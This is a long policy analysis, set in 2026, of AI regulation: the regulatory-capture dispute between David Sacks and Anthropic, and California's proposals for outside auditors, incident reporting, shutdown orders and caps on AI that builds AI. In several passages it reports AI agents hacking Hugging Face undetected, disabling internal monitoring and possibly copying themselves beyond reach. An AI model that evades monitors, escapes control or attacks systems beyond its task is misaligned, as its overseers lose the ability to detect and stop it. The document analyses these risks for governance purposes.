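David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's main AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He says the company uses fear to get rules that only large companies can afford. In October 2025, he called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic was ambivalent about SB 1047, and most state AI laws cover subjects such as hiring, deepfakes and children's chatbots.

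The economic argument behind the charge that these laws protect large companies is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with the RAISE Act, about $1.1 million, would be trivial for a large developer but would equal 11% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a year. Whether a law protects large companies therefore depends heavily on which companies it exempts.

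Amodei defended himself in August 2026 by writing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He gave the example of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The evidence supports him on SB 53, since its main duties fall on about five companies, including Anthropic.

#### The November 2026 proposal

Anthropic now wants a much stronger federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a way to control the overall pace of progress. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither possible nor desirable.

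Sacks called this obvious regulatory capture. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building. He would be right if the law covered a company that adapts someone else's model for its own staff. A law with SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt almost all such companies.

The fight is partly over how much computing power a model must use in training to count as a frontier model. In October, Sacks criticized a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting the threshold at 10^25 training operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold. The initial training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just under the bill's threshold, and start-ups will reach it as computing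 gets cheaper. Sacks's warning that the bill would affect more than the biggest companies is reasonable if the threshold stays fixed and the bill has no exemption for small companies. He also conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".

The speed limit could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who has to obey it. VandeHei and Allen describe a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. Suppose the leading company produces a new generation of models every six months and a rival is one generation behind. If both have to wait 75 days each time, the rival stays one generation behind, and the gap grows from six months to about eight and a half. If only the leader has to wait, the rival gains 75 days per generation and catches up by the third.

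Amodei wrote in August that he would prefer to slow the very best models without holding back companies that are catching up. Anthropic would lose much of its lead under that approach. A delay for every company could protect that lead, so lawmakers who worry about regulatory capture should look closely at which companies a bill would slow.

Other parts of the plan are unusual requests for a company trying to protect its position, which would gain more from one predictable national law and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

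The charge is harder to dismiss for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's products. Anthropic did not sign a July industry letter defending such models, Willison (2026) noted, and it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which rivals can use to copy a model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic says it has never supported a ban on open-weight models, but a strict rule on monitoring users could have the same effect, and Anthropic would benefit.

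#### Motives and remedies

Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic's motives matter. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges its leaders sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the terms even if he is sincere, because his company is winning the race. Noah (2026), in the *New Republic* article *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not write. Karpf and Noah would address possible regulatory capture with more independent rules, whereas Sacks wants fewer rules.

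Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He has mocked the idea of an AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and predicts long queues of models awaiting approval. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about queues, because restaurants do not need an inspection before serving each new dish.

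Sacks also has a financial interest, since venture investors do better if start-ups can grow without new costs. A financial motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, whichever side makes it, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

#### The employees' letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signers wanted the option to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter was addressed to the federal government, so it did not directly support any state bill.

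The number of signers soon reached 1,224. Early figures in Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show how support varied.

| Company | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Most employees did not sign, but they did not necessarily disagree.

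The letter is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because it has no compute threshold, license or audit that could burden a smaller rival, and people from competing companies signed it. It is stronger evidence that many people who build these models worry about them. However, half of the signers in the early figures worked at Anthropic, which attracts people who already care about safety.

A coordinated slowdown could also harm the public by limiting competition, since a few companies would be agreeing to release better products more slowly. One of the OpenAI signers mentioned antitrust problems. Government supervision would reduce the danger to competition, especially if officials set the pace and the companies could not use the agreement to keep new competitors out.

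### Donors who fear extinction

Critics make a similar charge against the safety groups. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who were both also early investors in Anthropic. If the same few people fund the research on a danger, the group that drafts a bill about it and the campaign to pass that bill, lawmakers may mistake the opinion of a small circle for a broad consensus.

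Election spending gives this charge some support. By late June, safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favor lighter rules, according to figures Rogelberg cites. However, Leading the Future had raised far more than it had spent by then. Anthropic and its chief executive are among the safety side's main backers, so the contest is not simply between charities and industry.

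But the main evidence of danger does not depend on these donors. The British government paid for the hacking tests in which OpenAI's models took over a simulated network, and OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Donors may have more influence over the forecasts of extinction, where the evidence is thinner and a small community of researchers does much of the research.

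Safety donors have a poor record with governors. Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul of New York removed the release ban from the RAISE Act. California lawmakers also cut the audits from SB 53. The donors seem to have more influence over which bills lawmakers consider than over what governors sign.

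## What stronger powers are governors now asking for, and would they work?

In November 2026, California's administration asked for powers over frontier AI that none of the three state laws provides. It wants the state to set safety standards, send in outside testers, order a dangerous model switched off and limit AI that builds AI. On December 7, state lawmakers introduced bills based on many of these ideas.

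Outside testing and wider incident reporting would probably work best, because they address what went wrong in 2026. A shutdown order could stop a model that a developer runs itself, but not one that other people have copied. A cap on automated AI research would be the hardest to measure, and the 2026 incidents are a weaker reason for it.

### How Newsom returned to ideas he had vetoed

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, gives his reasons. It says that AI agents had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes "undetected for months". The order also cites several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, but gives no details. It adds that some company leaders had asked for stricter rules and that Congress had not acted.

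Public alarm had also grown. Kuang reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic earlier that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed.

In the order, the governor asked the state's Government Operations Agency whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. Large developers would have to host outside evaluators in their labs. Outsiders would verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Frontier models would need a "kill switch" that an outside body regularly checked. Companies would also have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of a model.

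All four resemble parts of SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, a shutdown capability and reports of some near misses. Newsom did not object to a kill switch in his message vetoing the bill, so his reversal on it is smaller than it looks. But the 2025 report by the experts he consulted after the veto does not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

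This time the agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford are academics who study how to govern technology. Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter. Newsom released the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The report went beyond his four questions by proposing state safety standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

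| Proposal | Under SB 53 now | Under the November report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Usually due in 15 days, mostly after someone is hurt | Usually due in 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state can order one |
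| AI that builds AI | No limit | The state can impose a cap |

### Standards and incident reports

State standards would close the largest gap in SB 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework that it wrote itself. Under the report's proposal, California would refer to national and international standards, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The state would not have to invent every test, but it would depend on outside bodies that may move slowly or leave the hardest questions open.

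The Governor of California says the baseline would apply to "all AI companies", a much broader group than the few developers that SB 53 regulates most heavily. A start-up that adapts someone else's model has little control over how that model was trained, so applying the same standard to it would burden it heavily and do little for safety. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping SB 53's revenue threshold or by writing much lighter standards for small companies.

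The case for wider incident reporting is stronger. Officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Newsom's order asked for a definition that would cover such incidents. Most reports would be due within 48 hours, and reports of "imminent catastrophic risks" within 24, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

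The shorter deadline would matter less than the broader definition. If OpenAI learned of its agents' role on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in, the shorter deadline would have required it to tell the state by July 18, three days before it told the public. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If the broader definition covered that activity, the state could have had about two months' warning.

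The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers removed from SB 53 in 2025. If the state puts testers inside AI companies, it should protect them when they report what they find.

One of the December bills would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). This could discourage reporting, because an engineer who might face prosecution has a reason not to look for a loss of control or record one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing people who hide an escape instead of everyone whose model escapes.

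### Who would pay the auditors?

An auditor who depends on an AI company for future work has a reason to judge it leniently. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

The November report proposes that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the license of one that lacked independence or technical skill. It also proposes that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers could not choose their own. Assigning auditors would more directly address the problem Saurous described, because even if a company still paid for the audit, it could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

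Assigning auditors would not solve the shortage of them. If only three organizations can test a frontier model properly, the state will hesitate to revoke any of their licenses, and each will audit the same few companies repeatedly. Auditors also hire from AI companies and lose staff to them. The state could depend less on these organizations by employing some of its own testers, as the UK does at its AI Security Institute.

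Who controls an evaluator's access matters as much as who pays the evaluator. METR and Redwood Research took no money for their investigation at OpenAI, but the company still chose the dates they could examine. An evaluator who works inside a lab throughout the year can notice things that a visitor would miss. A law would have to let that evaluator choose what to examine and send findings to the state without the company's approval.

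California has already begun to build this system. In early September Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors. His order gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria that verification organizations must meet, and until December 1 for initial work under the auditor law. If a bill required state-licensed evaluators much before the summer of 2027, none would be available.

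The report also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. The surcharge is unlikely to raise much. If five developers each paid $10 million a year for audits and the surcharge were 10%, the state would collect $5 million a year. By comparison, New York's Empire AI started with more than $400 million.

### What a shutdown order could reach

California would use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models. Newsweek reported that the state is considering several layers of intervention. For instance, officials might have a company cut off its agents' internet access or stop one group of tests while customers kept using the product.

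Whether an order works depends on who is running the model.

| Where the model is running | Could an order stop it? |
|---|---|
| On computers the developer owns or rents | Yes, if the company obeys and its controls work |
| On a cloud company's service, under license | Probably, if the law also covers the cloud company |
| On other people's computers, from openly published weights | No |
| On a thief's computers | No |
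| On outside computers to which the model has copied itself | Only if someone finds every copy |

The location of the developer's own computers is a smaller obstacle than it seems. California's courts can order a company based in San Francisco to turn off a model wherever it runs, even though the state cannot send officers into a data center in Texas. The company might argue that the order unlawfully burdens trade in other states. That argument would be much weaker against an order to stop an internal test, because no hospital or business in another state would be relying on the model.

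A Chinese company with no staff or property in California could ignore an order. The state might still be able to make American cloud companies stop hosting the company's model, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The state would therefore have to act before an open-weight model is released. Testing the model beforehand could do some good, but the power to order a shutdown after release would have almost no effect.

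The switch might fail even on a developer's own computers. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. An agent that can turn off a monitor might also be able to interfere with a shutdown system connected to the same network. That is a good reason to have outsiders test the switch regularly, as Newsom's order suggested, and to keep part of it where the agents cannot reach it.

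A shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not know its agents were responsible until Hugging Face contacted it, and state officials could not have ordered a shutdown in response to activity that neither they nor the company knew about. The power would mainly be useful as a backstop when officials have good information and a company will not act on it.

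That case is plausible, because a company that stopped its best model could lose a lead worth billions of dollars. The lawyer Parag Amin compared a required kill switch to a fire extinguisher, telling Newsweek that a business keeps one "in the event of an emergency". That comparison fits the requirement to build a switch, but the state's power to use it is more like a fire marshal's power to close a building, where the main worry is that the marshal will be wrong.

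### Who should judge an emergency?

In California the obvious candidate is the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53. It knows how to act quickly and coordinate with the police and utilities, but it has little experience with AI. One of the December bills, AB 1, includes plans for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could help if the state can hire people able to evaluate frontier models.

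A mistaken order could be expensive. Suppose that switching off a popular model for one day costs the developer and its customers $500 million, while stopping an internal test costs $5 million. The order is worth its cost if:

chance that the order prevents a disaster × damage from the disaster > cost of the order

| Damage from the disaster | Chance needed to stop a released model | Chance needed to stop an internal test |
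|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 0.05% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.005% |

The figures are invented, but the difference between the two columns is realistic. It suggests that a law should let officials stop an internal test on fairly weak evidence, but that it should require much better evidence before they switch off something that millions of people use. The 2026 incidents mostly involved internal tests.

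The evidence could include an evaluator's findings, records of what the model had done, or a victim's report. Officials should not need proof that a catastrophe was about to happen, because they would rarely get it in time. But a law that mentioned only "danger" or "unreasonable risk" would repeat a weakness of SB 1047. A better law would list specific triggers, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or continuing an attack after the developer had tried to stop it.

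A company would also need a way to appeal. The Constitution usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy food it considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterward. A shutdown law could likewise let an order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within days.

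If an appeal automatically suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous model running just by filing one. If the order had no time limit, an official's mistake could ruin a company before a court heard the case. An order that expired after perhaps a week unless a judge renewed it would reduce both problems, and would make it harder for a governor to use the power to punish a company that had criticized the state.

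### Can a state cap AI that builds AI?

A cap would need to limit something the state can measure. If it applied only when AI designed its successor without human input, a company could easily avoid it by having one employee approve each step.

California Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from the San Francisco Peninsula, has introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the reports, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

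The California bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could use for recursive self-improvement, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill would set minimum spending on safety and security and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also allow limits on how fast or how far AI abilities advance.

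A verifier could probably confirm a company's total computing use, because large data centers are hard to hide and companies keep records of what they pay for and which teams use it. Dividing the total into categories would cause more disputes. The same AI agent might write code for a customer product and for the next model on the same day. Research on how to control a model can also make it more useful, so a company could label much of its ordinary development as safety work.

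A cap on the share of computing also allows a company to use more computing as it grows. With a 20% cap, a company with 1 million chips could use 200,000 of them for automated AI research. If it bought another million, it could use 400,000. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of a related worry about including fractional compute caps among its measures.

Efficiency would weaken the cap further. According to the estimates discussed earlier, the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If automated research became more efficient at similar rates, the state would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the amount of research steady. For a company whose total computing did not change, a 20% cap would have to fall to about 6.7% within a year at the slowest rate:

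20% ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7%

The state would need to cut the cap by about 24% every quarter. At the fastest rate, it would need to cut the cap by about 64% every quarter, reaching a third of 1% within the year. Nobody knows which rate applies, so officials would have to guess the correct cap while companies pressed them to raise it.

A waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research would be easier to enforce than a rule that requires sorting every chip's work into three categories. Verifiers would need to know only when the company finished the model and when its researchers began using it. Those dates could still cause arguments, because companies update their models constantly, but there would be fewer of them.

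Either limit could also push research into other states or give Chinese developers time to catch up. If only five labs have to slow down, the sixth has a strong incentive to stay just outside the group until it has passed them. The state could update the list of covered labs, but it could do little about a foreign lab that did not need Californian customers.

These problems are good reasons not to rely on a precise cap, but weaker reasons not to measure automated research at all. The November report proposes making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which nobody outside the companies can currently see. Even a rough figure would help officials notice a sudden rise, even if they could not say exactly which work to count.

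### Should a cap start now?

The November report would impose a cap only if automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign group AI Special Session wants one immediately because it fears the state will recognize the danger too late. The December bills take two other approaches.

| | How it would limit automated AI research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| November report | A standby power to impose a cap | Officials must notice the danger in time |
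| SB 27 | Limits on computing that officials adjust every quarter | Companies and verifiers must agree on what counts |
| SB 11 | A temporary moratorium | It would stop useful research along with dangerous research |

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described the moratorium as part of a Senate package that would also create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans.

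The campaigners are right that a standby power could be slow. With monthly reports and quarterly decisions, officials might not respond to a change in a company's research for about four months. By then, a company that produces a new generation of models every six months could be two-thirds of the way to the next one. A standby power would also be easy to challenge in court, because a company could dispute whether the risk had become "material".

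Nobody can yet say where an immediate cap should be set. If officials set it too high, it would change nothing and might give the public false confidence. If they set it too low, it would hold back medical and scientific work that depends on better models, and a court might block it for lack of evidence. A moratorium would not require a number, but the state would still have to define the forbidden research and the conditions for resuming it.

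The state could start with monthly disclosure and a short waiting period, and add a stricter cap that takes effect only if specific conditions are met. That would give officials information they need in any case, with much smaller drawbacks than a ban. Someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself beyond human control would consider this far too timid. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 for roughly that reason, since he thinks such self-improvement could be less than a year away. He says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year ago, because he would have worried too much that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

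### The bills and the next governor

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act, is the more moderate of the two leading bills. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. The bill would place independent evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models, PYMNTS reported in *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It would also strengthen enforcement of SB 53 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

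The bill would lower California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and so could cover some important models that SB 53 misses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, would cross the new threshold if later training added about 6% to the compute used in its initial training. With a lower threshold, a revenue test to exempt start-ups would also matter more.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and his office sponsors only a few bills a year. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he and Becker call the limits in SB 27 "speed limits". Some OpenAI employees have endorsed both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he hoped Google would support them. Their employers may not agree, and companies often support the idea of a bill before they try to narrow its text.

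Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which is already law. It creates the verification organizations that the other proposals for outside testing depend on.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who takes office in January, will probably decide what happens to the new bills. During the campaign he promised "Accountability First, With Industry at the Table", and his campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* page described rules that companies would help shape but not control. In November he went further and promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

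Becerra's position has become more specific, but it is not a complete reversal. His campaign page had already named harms that could arise when AI "accelerates dangerous capabilities or operates beyond human oversight". His November promise covers reporting and shutdowns but does not commit him to a cap. He could sign a version of AB 1 and veto SB 27 without breaking that promise.

#### Is a special session still worth calling?

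Newsom raised the idea of a special session in September but wanted legislative leaders to agree first. Lawmakers have since introduced their bills in the regular session, which begins in earnest on January 4 (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

A special session could still make a law take effect sooner. Under California's constitution, most bills passed in a regular session take effect on January 1 of the following year, while bills passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends. If a special session passed a bill and ended on January 31, 2027, the law would take effect on May 2. The same bill passed in the regular session that year would normally take effect eight months later, on January 1, 2028.

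Lawmakers can get the same result without a special session if two-thirds of each chamber vote to make a bill urgent, because an urgent bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The main obstacle is therefore getting enough lawmakers to agree. A special session would focus attention and make delay more embarrassing, but it would also leave less time to correct the vague definitions in several of these proposals.

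Newsom said the executive order he announced on December 1 would let agencies "hit the ground running" on laws that he thought could pass within months, KQED reported. Agencies could draft rules, plan how to hire experts and work out how to receive reports, but they could not make a company accept an evaluator or obey a shutdown order until the Legislature passed a law. Becerra could also cancel the order after taking office.

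Federal law could override some of these proposals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warned that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. The narrower FRONTIER Act might override the proposals on testing and reporting, which are the most likely to work, but leave the shutdown power and the cap in place.

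### New York and other states

New York already has part of what California is seeking, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and an AI office, DIGIT, that can write its own rules on reporting.

In the fall of 2026, Governor Hochul's administration focused on building up that office and the new research center at Binghamton University. These steps go further than the near copy of SB 53 that she proposed in December 2025. But Hochul would need the legislature to pass a new law to get mandatory safety standards, a shutdown power or a cap.

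She would also have to reconsider her decision to drop the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases. A new bill could name the tests a model must pass, which would answer her complaint that the original ban wasn't specific enough.

Utah's Governor Cox has asked Congress for incident reports and independent evaluation, which overlap with California's proposals. He and Newsom disagree mainly about which government should act. If several states adopted shutdown powers, they would need to agree on who could use them. Otherwise, a developer might receive one order to stop a model and another to keep it running for emergency services.

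### New evidence or politics?

Newsom has a good argument that the facts changed. In his 2024 veto message, he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI could do. Two years later, AI agents had broken into real companies without being told to, and their developers had been slow to notice. If he meant what he wrote in 2024, these incidents gave him reason to reconsider.

A committee of British MPs from three parties, with no stake in California politics, reached similar conclusions in a report finished on November 10, eight days before Newsom released his. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in UK law, including independent verification, incident reporting, controls on internal use and a "power to stop". The committee may have read Newsom's September order, but the similarity makes it less likely that his proposals were only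 campaign material.

Politics probably affected the timing and presentation. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, released the report in Washington, and in his statement he attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that he asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". He will leave office before most of these powers could be used, so any blame for a mistaken shutdown would fall on Becerra.

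Newsom's use of one statistic suggests how much his emphasis has changed. In his 2024 veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which implied that the state had a lot to lose. In his September 2026 order, he used the same figure alongside a claim that regulation and growth are "fully compatible". California's record investment after SB 53 gives that claim some support, but SB 53 is a much lighter law than the ones he now wants.

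The new evidence strongly supports wider reporting and outside checks, because developers missed or misunderstood what their own agents were doing. It gives some support to a shutdown power, but it is much less informative about recursive self-improvement, which these incidents did not involve. The argument for a cap still rests mostly on forecasts, warnings from people who build the models, and the fear that the first clear evidence would come too late to act on.
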